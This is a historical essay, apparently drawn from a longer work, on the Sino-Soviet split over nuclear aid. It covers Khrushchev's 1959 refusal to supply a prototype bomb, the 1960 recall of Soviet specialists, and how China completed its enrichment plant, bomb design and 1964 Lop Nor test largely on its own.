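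Shen and Xia write that the shelling caught Moscow off guard. The date was a surprise, but Moscow may already have known that an attack was possible. Pantsov and Pivovarov found that on 17 July the Soviet Foreign Ministry had learned from an American news agency of Chinese plans for a campaign against Taiwan on 23 or 24 July. The ministry wanted Yudin to warn Beijing against it, but Khrushchev and Mikoyan asked it not to burden him with the task. The rumour had the wrong date, and Moscow did not pursue it. Khrushchev was probably offended less by the attack itself than by Mao's failure to mention it when they met.

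During the crisis, Taiwanese aircraft fired several American heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles over Wenzhou, in coastal Zhejiang province. One fell without exploding. Soviet advisers reported it to Moscow, which asked to examine it. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said they could not part with the missile because they were studying it. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew his offer of material on the R-12 missile. When China handed over the Sidewinder several months later, it had been badly reassembled and its heat sensor was missing. The Soviet side could not tell whether the Chinese had lost the sensor or kept it.

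Shen and Xia base their account on Khrushchev's memoirs and treat his refusal to supply the prototype bomb as retaliation. They also cite a calmer version in a book by Khrushchev's son Sergei. According to Sergei, Khrushchev came to regret the 1957 agreement after the Taiwan crisis and consulted Efim Slavsky, the minister of Medium Machine-Building. He decided that a sample R-12 might still go to China but that the prototype bomb "must be reconsidered". If relations did not improve, the Soviet attitude to China's mastery of atomic technology would be "the later the better". The two versions differ on the R-12, though Khrushchev may have changed his mind about it. In Sergei's version he considered the bomb separately from other weapons, which fits what he did in 1959 better than pure retaliation does.

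### The 1959 letter

By the first half of 1959 the prototype was ready to ship, and Soviet officials were asking the party leadership whether to send it. Khrushchev called a special meeting, which decided against it. On 20 June, as a Chinese delegation was about to leave for talks in Moscow, the Soviet party's Central Committee approved a letter to its Chinese counterpart. A counsellor from the Soviet embassy gave the letter to Zhou Enlai on 26 June. Shen and Xia print the full text in translation.

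About half of the Soviet letter concerns the talks in Geneva, where the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since the previous autumn. The Soviet leaders reported agreement on most of the treaty's articles. The main obstacle was underground testing, which instruments could not yet detect reliably. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested a fixed number of inspections in each country every year. Moscow had accepted, and President Eisenhower, after first refusing, had said he would study the idea. The Soviet leaders expected a summit meeting soon and thought a permanent ban was within reach.

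They turned to the bomb only after this, writing that China's minister responsible for the nuclear industry "has now requested" a sample bomb and design data. They did not mention the 1957 agreement, so a delivery that Moscow had promised and that was due that month appears in the letter as a new and badly timed Chinese request. They added that Western governments might wreck the effort for peace if they learned that Moscow was giving China a nuclear weapon.

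The Soviet leaders proposed to "concentrate the efforts of Soviet experts" on building up China's nuclear industry, without saying that this meant refusing other help. The heading in the Chinese file copy, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive reproduces, is blunter, calling it a letter "on Not Giving China Samples of Nuclear Weapons and Technical Information". Shen and Xia's English title for the letter has the phrase "temporary halt", but neither word appears in the text below.

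The softer reading rests on one passage in the letter. Soviet experts estimated that China still needed at least two years to produce fissile material, and Moscow hoped to learn in that time what the West really intended on testing. The two countries could then decide "how we should jointly act". Moscow was promising a decision in about two years, but not the bomb. In the next paragraph, the Soviet leaders explained that if the three powers at the Geneva talks signed a permanent ban, a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon it and blame the Soviet Union. So China must not test if the talks succeeded. Moscow could reconsider freely only if they failed, and it told Beijing how hard it was working for their success. The letter ended by offering, in place of a Chinese bomb, an assurance that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country.

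A test ban would have made the prototype even more useful to China. The Soviet Union had already tested the 1951 design, so Chinese engineers could have had some confidence in an exact copy without testing it themselves. They could not have had that confidence in a bomb designed from their own calculations, especially one that used implosion.

Designers can start work without fissile material, so the argument that China could not yet use the data was weaker than it looked, even if the estimate of two years was honest. They can do calculations, test the explosive shell with ordinary metal in place of uranium, and learn to machine the parts while others finish the enrichment plant. The plant's managers also learn from the design how much uranium to make and how pure it must be.

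The two years ended in June 1961, ten months after the Soviet specialists had left. That September the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, so the reason it had given China for withholding the bomb no longer applied. By then, however, relations between the two countries were too poor for them to reopen the question.

### What moved Khrushchev

Chinese leaders came to regard the test-ban talks as either a pretext or a betrayal. There is good evidence that Soviet concern about the talks was real. Clemens shows that China's place in a ban had troubled Soviet negotiators for months. In July 1957 the Soviet representative, Valerian Zorin, had seen no reason why China should not join. In December 1958 his successor in the Geneva talks, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected to a clause that would let other states accede, and warned the West against letting "a genie from a bottle". On 12 June 1959, eight days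 before the letter, Moscow radio attacked the American argument that nobody could trust a ban without China's signature. News that the Soviet Union was sending China a bomb would have strengthened that argument.

But Moscow had both sought a test ban and offered China nuclear weapons since 1957. It proposed a halt to testing in December 1957, two months after promising China the bomb, and renewed the promise in October 1958, the month the Geneva conference opened. Khrushchev tolerated the conflict while a treaty was distant, but by June 1959 he believed one was close, and the prototype bomb was due for delivery. The talks explain why he decided to withhold it then, but he might have done so without them.

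The retired ambassador Roland Timerbaev writes that Khrushchev stopped helping China with nuclear weapons because he feared that its leaders might drag the Soviet Union into a conflict with the United States. In Moscow in November 1957, Mao had told foreign communist leaders that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. Shen and Xia note that this shocked Khrushchev but did not affect nuclear aid, which ran smoothly for most of the following year. Then Mao shelled Jinmen, and Khrushchev had to take such talk as a sign of what Mao might do. Victor Gobarev goes further and suggests that Khrushchev came to fear a Chinese bomb aimed at the Soviet Union itself. That fear was common in Moscow later, but there is less evidence of it in the record of 1959.

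Khrushchev himself gave anger as the explanation, but it doesn't fit well with what he withheld. If he had been punishing Mao for the Sidewinder, he would have cut whatever hurt most. Yet in 1959 he kept supplying the Chinese navy and sending missile experts, and held back the one item that could start a nuclear war or prevent a treaty. Anger probably made the decision easier and more satisfying.

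Shen and Xia put most weight on Khrushchev's position at home. When he was weak, he had given Mao nuclear help in return for support that he no longer needed by 1958. This explains why he could risk offending Mao, but his security gave him no reason to do so. A month after he became premier as well as party leader in March 1958, he was still writing to Zhou that the prototype would come quickly.

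Most likely, the Jinmen crisis persuaded Khrushchev that Mao should not have the bomb, or not soon, and the approach of a test ban gave him a deadline and an argument he could put in a letter. The decision seems to have been his own. In the spring of 1960, members of a Soviet trade delegation hinted to the Chinese that the model bomb ought to go to China under the agreement, but that "someone" disagreed.

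### Ships and missile experts keep coming

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev at first meant the refusal only as a warning. Their main evidence is that Soviet military aid continued at the time. On 2 February 1959, soon after the Sidewinder dispute, the Soviet government signed an agreement to sell the Chinese navy five types of vessel and two types of missile. It also sold drawings and devices for 51 kinds of equipment, such as radar and sonar, and gave China permission to manufacture them. The navy's leaders were especially pleased. Seven months after Mao had raged at Yudin about a joint fleet, Moscow was providing much of what Zhou had originally requested, with no Soviet share in the ownership.

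This agreement shows that Khrushchev could be furious with Mao and still keep up conventional aid, but it came more than four months before the letter, so it cannot show what he meant by the letter. Later events are better evidence. At about the time they suspended the prototype, Soviet party officials approved a plan to send more defence specialists and professors to China. Khrushchev personally signed the order sending six of them for one or two years, starting in September 1959. Their subjects included multi-stage rockets, computers for missile guidance and infrared technology, the field of the Sidewinder's missing sensor. A government determined to keep China from becoming a nuclear power would hardly have sent someone to teach the design of multi-stage rockets, which are most useful for carrying warheads very long distances. Soviet engineers also stayed at the nuclear plants, as the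 letter had promised.

The letter, however, was a poor warning. According to Khrushchev's son, Khrushchev wanted relations to improve before he would send the prototype, but the letter did not state this condition. It did not mention Jinmen or the Sidewinder, and it attributed the delay to negotiations in Geneva over which China had no control. Nobody had told Mao that his behaviour was the problem, so he could not try to win back the bomb by changing it. The Soviet leaders could have offered to send the prototype once China agreed to consult them before using force, though China might have refused.

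China was also unwilling to bargain. Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser, recalled that when Moscow asked in 1959 for China's views on the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese answered that they expected the Soviet Union to carry out its agreements and provide equipment for making the "final products".

### October 1959 and the secrecy resolution

Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, then flew to Beijing for the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic. His talks with Mao on 2 October went badly. The minutes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Discussion between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1959), open with Khrushchev relaying what Eisenhower had told him about China on 27 September. An editor's note to another version, the same archive's *Record of Conversation of N. S. Khrushchev* (1959), describes a "tense and disagreeable" exchange about Taiwan and American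 prisoners in China, followed by an hour's break. The two leaders then argued about the uprising in Tibet and the border fighting with India.

China had killed several Indian guards on the disputed border a little over a month before the meeting. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Mao and Khrushchev fought over China India border dispute*, Khrushchev then issued a statement through TASS, the Soviet news agency, calling on both sides to negotiate. The Chinese took this neutrality between a communist ally and a capitalist neighbour as a great insult. At the meeting, Khrushchev told Mao that the trouble in Tibet and the tension with India were China's own fault.

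Shen and Xia date the hardening of Soviet nuclear policy from this quarrel. Deliveries of equipment and documents slowed, and Moscow forbade its specialists to give the Chinese key data or suggestions. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy was reporting that Soviet officials ignored, delayed or refused every request connected with nuclear weapons. Nie Rongzhen told Mao on 3 July that the Soviet side was "delaying", "putting off" and "ignoring", and that the door had already shut in defence science. He added that some of the newly arrived specialists had come only as observers.

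The Soviet security services had complaints too. On 21 December 1959 the KGB received a report on a visit by Yuri Rabotnov, a Soviet academician, to the Institute of Mechanics in Beijing. Chinese scientists had questioned him on several classified subjects but had not let him learn even basic facts about their own laboratories. The report included a complaint that Soviet scientists abroad often broke the secrecy rules. On Khrushchev's instructions, three heads of Central Committee departments then drafted a resolution. They included Yuri Andropov, who later led the KGB and then the country, and Ivan Serbin, who had ordered Vorobyev to Beijing in 1957. The party's Secretariat approved their text on 16 March 1960.

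The resolution required Soviet specialists abroad to follow the existing rules on classified information and not to show foreigners secret material "beyond agreement". It cancelled nothing, and China could still claim, at least on paper, whatever a signed agreement listed. But China lost the help that friendly Soviet colleagues had given without checking the contract, which had been a large part of what Vorobyev's team provided.

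### The recall

The nuclear specialists began to leave before Moscow announced that anyone was going.

| Date in 1960 | Step |
|---|---|
| June | Moscow recalls all its experts from the Institute of Atomic Energy (formerly Qian Sanqiang's Institute of Physics) and stops supplying research equipment |
| 6 July | Eight specialists at the Beijing Institute of Nuclear Engineering Design receive orders to go home early |
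| 8 July | The five specialists in charge of installing equipment at Lanzhou leave |
| 16-18 July | Moscow tells the Chinese government that it is withdrawing all its experts and advisers |
| 23 August | The last specialists in the nuclear industry are back in the Soviet Union |

Sources give two dates for the announcement. Taiwan Today quotes the *People's Daily* of July 1963 as saying that the Soviet side gave notice on 16 July. The Wilson Center Digital Archive dates the Soviet embassy's written note, *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), to 18 July, but its editors say the surviving copy is undated and they took the day from other sources. An oral warning followed by a written note would explain the difference.

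In the note, the Soviet government accused Chinese officials of pressing political literature on Soviet experts, above all an anthology called *Long Live Leninism*, and of drawing them into arguments against their own party. It said that on 19 May an office director at an electrical research institute in Guangzhou had invited the experts to discuss the book, and that a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff had lectured Soviet military advisers on war and peace. It also claimed that Chinese staff had ignored the experts' advice, spied on them and made a show of burning their technical recommendations. It said the experts had therefore asked to go home, and that Moscow was recalling them "in accordance with their own wishes".

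Some of these complaints were certainly true. China was campaigning openly against Soviet policy that spring, and foreign engineers must have found it tiresome. But the claim that the experts had asked to leave does not fit the nuclear specialists, who left on orders. The note also did not mention nuclear work. Khrushchev gave the same account in a letter of the same date to the East German communists (*Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, 1960). He put the number of specialists still in China at about 1,500, already more than a third below the 1958 figure. The *People's Daily* later gave the number as 1,300 or more.

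Khrushchev told the East Germans that he had offered to withdraw the specialists twice before, at the end of 1956 and in 1958, and that China had asked him both times to let them stay. This time Beijing did not plead. On 11 July, a week before the note, Zhou wrote instructions for handling departures. Chinese officials should warmly see off specialists whose contracts had ended and generally not ask them to stay. If Moscow wanted to withdraw people early, officials should try once to keep them, and if Moscow went ahead without China's agreement, they should express regret.

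The specialists took important blueprints and other papers with them. President Lyndon Johnson, speaking two days after the Chinese test of 1964, described Soviet technicians leaving "with the blueprints under their arms". But Song Renqiong, then the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, recalled in his memoirs that some Soviet experts left important documents behind for their Chinese colleagues. Neither his account nor the official history is precise about which documents went and which stayed, so it is hard to say how useful the ones left behind were. Some experts left them a few months after a resolution on guarding secrets, which suggests that not everyone wanted to go. The machines that Soviet engineers had already installed stayed in place.

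### What Moscow had left to withhold

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing (not the later Soviet leader), called the refusal of the prototype a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it. Shen and Xia cite his memoirs through the historian Lorenz Lüthi.

He was right about the outcome but dated it a year too early. In June 1959 Moscow still had much to bargain with. Its engineers were installing the machines at Lanzhou, much of the equipment for other plants had yet to arrive, and China was counting on Soviet uranium hexafluoride to start enrichment. A threat to withhold these things would have worried Beijing far more than the loss of a model bomb, but Khrushchev never made that threat clearly. In the summer of 1960 he withdrew the people and the supplies all at once, leaving himself nothing more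 to offer or withhold. Clemens reports that Soviet exports to China also fell by more than half in 1961.

Chinese leaders had meanwhile begun to make themselves harder to pressure. In his July report Nie complained that Chinese staff in Moscow kept pressing for overdue deliveries, which made China look desperate and the Soviet side "even more cocky and more controlling". He had told them to ask lightly and drop the matter if nothing came. He also wanted China to keep its side of every agreement and record what Moscow failed to supply. On 18 July Mao remarked that it was just as well that Khrushchev would not hand over advanced technology, because the debt would have been hard to repay. There is some bravado in this, but Mao had given Khrushchev political support in 1957 in return for Soviet help, and now owed him much less.

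Chinese support for Soviet disarmament policy was one of the things Moscow had received in return for its aid. According to the Wilson Center, that support ended when the aid did. In December 1957 Beijing endorsed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests. On 14 October 1960 the Chinese Foreign Ministry told its embassies that China could not possibly agree to Khrushchev's call for complete disarmament while imperialism existed.

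The change began earlier than these two documents suggest. According to Arkhipov, Moscow asked China in 1958 to back a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons and got no reply, while aid was still flowing. In February 1960, months before the recall, a Chinese magazine called disarmament an "impractical fantasy". Soviet aid had secured Chinese votes for a policy that China's leaders never believed in, and keeping their support took more aid as Khrushchev came closer to a treaty. By 1959 he could keep it only by arming China, which might lose him the treaty.

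By 1962 Khrushchev could no longer influence China's position even by consulting it. According to the Chinese account that Clemens quotes, Moscow told Beijing on 25 August that it had responded favourably to an American proposal under which nuclear powers would not pass on weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other countries would promise not to build them. The Chinese government replied in three memoranda, the last on 6 June 1963, that Moscow was free to promise the Americans not to give China such help, but could not promise on China's behalf that China would not build nuclear weapons.

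The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August 1963 that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Ten days later the Chinese government said publicly that in 1959 Moscow "unilaterally tore up the agreement on new technology for national defense" and refused to give China a sample bomb. It described this as a gift for Khrushchev to take to his talks with Eisenhower that September.

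Clemens, writing in 1965 without access to the letter, doubted the part about the gift. He argued that Khrushchev's trip had not yet been arranged in June 1959 and that Khrushchev would hardly have told Washington so much about his quarrel with Mao. The letter supports him, since it shows that Moscow was afraid the West would discover the arrangement. It also contradicts the Chinese claim that there was not the slightest sign of a test-ban treaty in June 1959, because half of it reports how close one was. The charge was still fair in substance, because Moscow had put an agreement with the West ahead of its promise to China and had said so in the letter.

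On 21 August 1963 Soviet spokesmen accused China of publishing and distorting classified information about the defences of the socialist countries, but they did not dispute that the agreement had existed. A month later the Soviet government accused China's leaders of wanting their own bomb "at any cost", and warned that more nuclear powers in the socialist camp would set off a chain reaction among the capitalist countries. Zhou Enlai had by then taken China's case to countries without nuclear weapons. On 5 September he told a visiting Kenyan delegation that the Partial Test Ban Treaty was "a huge swindle", which let the Americans go on testing underground and arming their allies while the Soviet Union, having signed, could not object.

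## How China finished the bomb, 1959-64

In September 1960, a few weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, Chinese officials reviewed the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build and counted nine as complete. Shen and Xia report several other totals from the review, which differ because each counts something different about the projects.

| Question about the 30 projects | Yes | No |
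|---|---|---|
| Was the design complete or nearly complete? | 16 | 14 |
| Had all or nearly all the equipment arrived? | 13 | 17 |
| Was the project itself complete? | 9 | 21 |
| Had work stopped entirely? | 9 | 21 |

Nine projects were complete, and twelve were unfinished but could continue. Another nine stopped because they depended on Soviet equipment and materials that never arrived. Where a design was missing, Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

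The totals come from Chinese officials, partly from a defence ministry paper of May 1963, when Beijing was collecting grievances against Moscow, so they may understate what the Soviet side had finished. They also count a minor facility the same as an enrichment plant, and for the bomb it mattered far more which projects were nearly ready than how many.

Lanzhou was basically complete and had most of its equipment, but the plutonium reactor had only its foundations and the reprocessing plant had no settled process yet. The official Chinese history of the nuclear industry covers this, and JPRS, a US government translation service, published much of it in English in *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988).

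### Uranium before plutonium

China originally planned to make its first bomb from plutonium. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reports that the delegation that went to Moscow in April 1956 did not at first ask for an enrichment plant, because it would cost too much and use too much electricity. During the talks, the delegates decided that China could not have a complete nuclear industry without one. They recalled reading that the Americans had built a small plant for about $500 million, and thought China could afford that. The request surprised the Soviet negotiators, who took two days to agree and offered machines that the Soviet Union had just retired and could repair.

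Beijing nearly dropped the plant soon afterwards because money was short. In 1956 Chinese planners considered postponing enrichment or sending Chinese uranium to the Soviet Union to be enriched. In March 1957 they decided to keep a plant in China but make it much smaller. Enrichment in the Soviet Union would have been cheaper, but it would have left China in 1960 with no plant and no one who had worked in one.

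Because of the Soviet cutoff, the Second Ministry made the uranium plants its "first line" and moved the plutonium plants to the "second line". It stopped building the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, in the Gansu desert, but kept scientists working on the technical problems. The reactor did not start until October 1966, two years after China's first test. A pilot reprocessing plant followed in 1968 and a full-sized one in 1970. China first tested a device containing plutonium in December 1968.

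This decision also put off the problem of fuel elements, the part of the industry where Soviet help had been weakest. A plutonium reactor needs them in large numbers but an enrichment plant needs none, so the lack of them did not delay the first bomb. Chinese engineers must have been able to make them by the time the reactor started in 1966. For the first bomb, China had to replace only the undelivered Soviet aid that one of the two routes needed.

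### An eight-year plan in a famine

China began planning to do without Soviet help a year before the specialists left. In July 1959, a few weeks after the Soviet letter about the prototype bomb, the party's leaders met at Lushan, in Jiangxi. Zhou Enlai told Song Renqiong and Liu Jie of the Second Ministry that the Central Committee had decided to start from the beginning and "spend eight years in developing the atomic bomb". He told them to cut back some programmes and concentrate on the most urgent problems. The ministry aimed to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have bombs in stock in eight.

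China later called the bomb Project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, June 1959. Soviet engineers kept working at the nuclear plants for another year, but Chinese leaders knew that this help might not last. In November 1959 Nie Rongzhen advised them to rely mainly on China's own efforts for special materials and to seek foreign aid only as a supplement.

The Lushan meeting is better known for Mao's dismissal of the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Great Leap Forward there. Peng had sent Mao the first formal plan for a weapons programme in 1955. The Great Leap, Mao's campaign to industrialise at high speed, was already causing a famine that killed tens of millions of people by 1961. The nuclear programme lost its Soviet support during the worst years of the famine.

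Gansu was among the provinces worst hit by the famine, and some workers at the Lanzhou plant thought of going home to farm. The Central Committee gave them preferential supplies, while the province and the city guaranteed the plant's coal and electricity and the workers' cooking oil and meat. The official history presents this as the party's concern for its workers, without mentioning that the food came from a province where other people were starving.

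In the summer of 1961, during the famine, China's leaders met at Beidaihe, a seaside resort east of Beijing, to discuss the defence industry, and argued over whether the country could afford the bomb. According to Chinese memoirs, some wanted to slow or stop work on missiles and nuclear weapons and spend the money on conventional arms and economic recovery, while others wanted to carry on. Nie argued for carrying on. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, supported him and said that China must have the weapons even if people had to pawn their trousers. Mao sided with them, and in July the Central Committee issued a decision on strengthening the nuclear industry and told the rest of the country to support it.

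This decision set back other projects. Chinese engineers had finished a first draft design for a nuclear submarine's power plant in June 1960, although the Soviets had refused to discuss the subject. The state dropped the submarine from its construction plans and kept only a small group working on it. The group did not get approval to build a test reactor on land until 1965.

In November 1962 the leadership set up a special commission to bring the first test forward. Zhou Enlai chaired it, and its other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. The Second Ministry could not order other ministries to supply it, and Lanzhou alone had needed design teams from the railway, electric power and construction authorities, besides its own ministry's staff. A commission of this rank could settle a dispute over priorities in one meeting. In December 1962, according to Zhang, the central government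 approved a first test in 1964, three years earlier than the 1959 plan implied.

### Lanzhou without its builders

According to the official history, Chinese managers used the year between the 1959 letter and the recall to speed up work at Lanzhou. By the autumn of 1959 the ministry's leaders expected to lose the Soviet engineers, and they wanted the main machines installed while the engineers were still there to answer questions. After the National Day holiday on 1 October they told the plant's managers to finish by the end of the year. The Soviet specialists on the site thought this basically impossible.

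Workers finished the main building on 18 December. The Soviet specialists inspected it, found it too dirty for diffusion machines, and said cleaning would take at least a month. The managers asked them to come back in three days. More than 1,400 people then cleaned the building for 24 hours without a break. The specialists were astonished and let installation begin, and the first group of machines was in place on 27 December.

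The official history shows how much the plant still depended on Soviet engineers. Six months after the letter, they were still inspecting the building, setting the standard of cleanliness and deciding when work could go on. Without them, the managers could have filled the building faster, but it would have been dirty. The history nevertheless presents the episode as a triumph of will over expert caution, ending in a banquet and toasts to the mass line, Mao's doctrine of relying on ordinary people's enthusiasm.

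The Soviet Union refused to accept Chinese apprentices at its own diffusion plants, so China also prepared to train operators at home. In September 1958 it began building a diffusion laboratory at the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, where Soviet experts gave what the official history calls rather comprehensive training. By the spring of 1960 the plant had 595 key staff with a preliminary understanding of the technology. They had handled real equipment and put questions to people who had run such plants. The Soviet refusal backfired, because it led China to build its own training centre, which kept teaching after the Soviet experts left.

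That spring, during a national campaign for technical innovation, some enthusiasts removed electrical equipment from the plant's main building to improve it, putting the plant at risk. Mao stopped this by remarking that a child has to learn to write block characters before attempting flowing script. The managers took this to mean that the staff should first learn to run the imported machines exactly as they were.

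The last Soviet experts at Lanzhou left on the morning of 3 August 1960, nearly four weeks after the five in charge of installation. Chinese workers saw them off, and some of the experts had said they wanted to stay until the job was done. The experts took some important technical data with them and burned some of the rest. Some of the main equipment was not in place. The Chinese technicians had studied parts of the process but had never run it, and they could not have practised at full scale anywhere else in China. Some of the staff concluded that they could finish the buildings but would never manage production.

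The managers met that afternoon to reorganise the work. They then spent months finding out exactly what they had, checking the quality of the construction, the skills of the staff, the documents and the stock of parts, and listing the problems they could not yet solve. This was slow work, and the dates show it:

| Date | Step at Lanzhou |
|---|---|
| 27 December 1959 | First group of machines installed, with Soviet help |
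| 3 August 1960 | Last Soviet experts leave |
| December 1961 | Trial treatment of the equipment for uranium hexafluoride begins |
| November 1962 | All machines assembled and installed |
| April 1963 | First group of machines starts |
| 14 January 1964 | First weapon-grade uranium |
| July 1964 | Whole plant in operation |

China thus took three and a half years after the experts left to produce weapon-grade uranium, at a plant that Chinese historians describe as basically complete in 1960. The building and machines were in place, but the staff still had to learn how to prepare the system, start it in the right order and cope with accidents, and they rehearsed all this before introducing any uranium. The dates come from the official history and from Zhang, who draws heavily on Chinese publications, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. No outside evidence contradicts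 these dates, and the plant must have started before the test in October 1964.

### The gas and the barriers

China could no longer count on the uranium hexafluoride that Moscow had promised for Lanzhou, the most expensive plant in the programme, which could not run without the gas. According to Zhang, Moscow refused in June 1960 to provide the technology for making it.

The Second Ministry had begun to build a large conversion works at Jiuquan that April, but could not wait for it. It asked the institute that specialised in processing uranium ore to make the intermediate compounds and the Institute of Atomic Energy to make the hexafluoride, each in a small improvised plant. People at the time called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The staff designed, built and equipped one of the plants within three months. The official history dates trial production of hexafluoride to December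 1960, while Zhang reports a first batch of 3.4 kilograms from a test line in October. The two dates probably refer to different facilities, with the improvised plant starting two months after the test line.

By October 1963 the improvised plant had made 18.5 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. Each bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium took roughly nine tonnes, so this was enough for about two bombs, though a diffusion plant also needs a good deal of the gas just to fill it. The large works at Jiuquan began production in November 1963 and sent its first batch to Lanzhou in February 1964, a month after Lanzhou had made its first weapon-grade uranium, so all of that first uranium had come through the improvised plant. Chemists at the institute had spent more than two years working beside Vorobyev's team, learning to handle enriched uranium and plutonium. They had to work out how to produce hexafluoride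 themselves, but in a laboratory that Soviet help had equipped and staffed.

The porous barriers were a different problem, because Moscow had kept the technology secret from the start. China did not have to solve it before its first test. All the machines at Lanzhou were in place by November 1962. Chinese accounts credit the first successful Chinese barrier to the metallurgist Wu Ziliang, who led a group in Shanghai drawn from several institutes, and date it to about 1963. If that date is right, Lanzhou's first uranium almost certainly passed through the Soviet barriers that had come with the machines.

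The barriers mattered more after the first bomb, because a diffusion plant wears them out and a second plant needs thousands more. In 1966 China began building another diffusion plant at Heping in Sichuan. It was running by 1970, ten years after the last Soviet engineer had left, so China must have been able to make barriers in quantity by then. Better barriers later helped raise Lanzhou's output too. Moscow's secrecy about the barrier, the most deliberate gap in its aid, had no visible effect on the date of the first bomb, though it would have had a large one if Khrushchev had also withheld the machines.

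### Designing a bomb without the model

The Second Ministry had founded its nuclear weapons institute, often called the Ninth Institute, in Beijing in 1958 to receive and study the Soviet material on the bomb. When Moscow refused to send the prototype and its drawings, the institute had nothing to study except notes from lectures given in the summer of 1958. In early 1960 its staff began to work out the science from first principles.

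Deng Jiaxian, a physicist in his mid-thirties with an American doctorate, ran the theoretical division. Many of his staff were recent graduates, and they worked with hand-cranked calculators and very little access to computers. To check their method, they calculated conditions inside the bomb at a critical moment, but their result did not match the figure from the Soviet lectures. They did the calculation again, got much the same answer, and kept repeating it with improvements for most of a year, nine times in all by the usual Chinese count.

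Zhou Guangzhao, the theorist who had praised the open debates at Dubna, came home in 1961 and joined the Chinese theorists. He looked for a general physical limit on what the figure could be, rather than repeat the calculation a tenth time. The Soviet figure violated that limit, so it had to be wrong, and the theorists could then trust their own method.

It is not known how the error arose. The lecturer may have misremembered, the interpreter may have misheard, or someone may have miscopied a digit. Deliberate deception is possible, but it fits badly with the lecturers' 1958 orders, and a competent theorist could easily have exposed it. With the drawings, the group could have settled the matter in an afternoon, but by the end of that year they understood the physics far better than people who had merely copied a design. The story has probably been somewhat embellished, but the official history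 also records more than a year of repeated calculations and tests at this stage.

The institute drew on facilities and staff from elsewhere in China. It had no test range, so it borrowed a firing range in the Beijing suburbs from the army's engineers for its explosives experiments. For neutron measurements it used equipment and some of the staff of the Institute of Atomic Energy, at the Tuoli laboratory that the Soviet Union had helped to build for peaceful research. In April 1961 Peng Huanwu, who had taken his doctorate under Max Born in Edinburgh, became one of the institute's deputy directors. Metalworkers who would make the bomb's nuclear parts moved to Beijing to practise while their factory was under construction.

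According to the official history, the theorists had a fairly systematic understanding of how the bomb would behave by the end of 1962. Deng submitted the theoretical design in March 1963 (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). That was three years after the work had started and almost a year before Lanzhou produced any uranium for the bomb. The design did not delay the first test, though the missing Soviet data would have shortened the design work.

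### The test at Lop Nor

Chinese leaders had chosen the remote desert near Lop Nor for the test site while Soviet advisers were still in the country, but construction began only on 1 April 1960, four months before the last Soviet nuclear specialists left. Construction took four years. Tens of thousands of labourers, including prisoners, worked in extreme heat and cold with little drinkable water. Nie Rongzhen acknowledged early Soviet help, but Chinese scientists and soldiers had to build the site and most of its measuring equipment themselves.

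In May 1964 a workshop at Jiuquan made the uranium core for the first bomb, and soon afterwards it made a second core as a reserve. By September the bomb was ready and the leadership had to decide whether to set it off. A test would show Washington and Moscow that China was close to having usable weapons before it had any means of delivering them, and intelligence reports had raised fears of an American strike on the nuclear plants. Some leaders therefore wanted to wait. Mao thought it was better to test early, because the bomb's purpose was to frighten people.

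At three in the afternoon on 16 October 1964, Chinese scientists exploded the bomb on top of a 102-metre steel tower. Its yield was about 22 kilotons, close to that of the first Soviet bomb and the Nagasaki bomb. When Mao heard the news, he asked for confirmation. Zhou Enlai announced the test that evening to 3,000 performers and guests in the Great Hall of the People. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power two days earlier, less than two weeks after he told his Japanese visitors that China could explode a bomb.

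In July 1959 Zhou had spoken of building the bomb in eight years, but it took five years and three months. The early finish partly reflects Chinese effort, but the plan was probably also cautious, since Zhou could not know how long the Soviet engineers would stay or how much they would leave behind.

### What Washington expected

The official history reports that when the Soviet experts left, some foreign observers predicted that China would have no atomic bomb for twenty years, but it does not name them. In April 1962, American intelligence analysts concluded in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, published by the U.S. State Department, that China was seeking its own nuclear weapons and missiles and had probably been working on the bomb since the early 1950s. Their start date was several years too early, since the Chinese leadership approved the programme only in January 1955.

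Photographs from spy planes and satellites then led analysts to revise their view. In the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, of July 1963, they wrote that China, with Soviet help, had begun a more ambitious programme in the late 1950s than they had thought likely, and was still working on it. The recall of 1960, public knowledge for three years, had not ended the programme.

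The American analysts made their most important mistake about the Lanzhou plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the plant appeared to them in June 1963 not to be fully working. From the size of its main building, about 1,900 feet by 150, they estimated that it could hold some 1,800 stages of diffusion machinery. They thought that making weapon-grade uranium took about 4,000 stages, which would need at least twice the floor area, so they expected China to put up a second building beside the first. In fact the first group of machines had started in April 1963, and the plant produced weapon-grade uranium in January 1964 without a second building. The analysts had made assumptions about what machines the building held and how the plant used them, which photographs of the roof could not confirm.

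The analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium because they believed that Lanzhou was too small. In late August 1964 they saw from satellite photographs that the Lop Nor site would be ready within about two months, but they thought a test before the end of the year unlikely because they could not tell where China would have got the plutonium. The State Department took the photographs more seriously, and at the end of September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said publicly that China might soon test a bomb. After the explosion, American aircraft collected debris from the atmosphere, and its composition showed that the bomb had used uranium.

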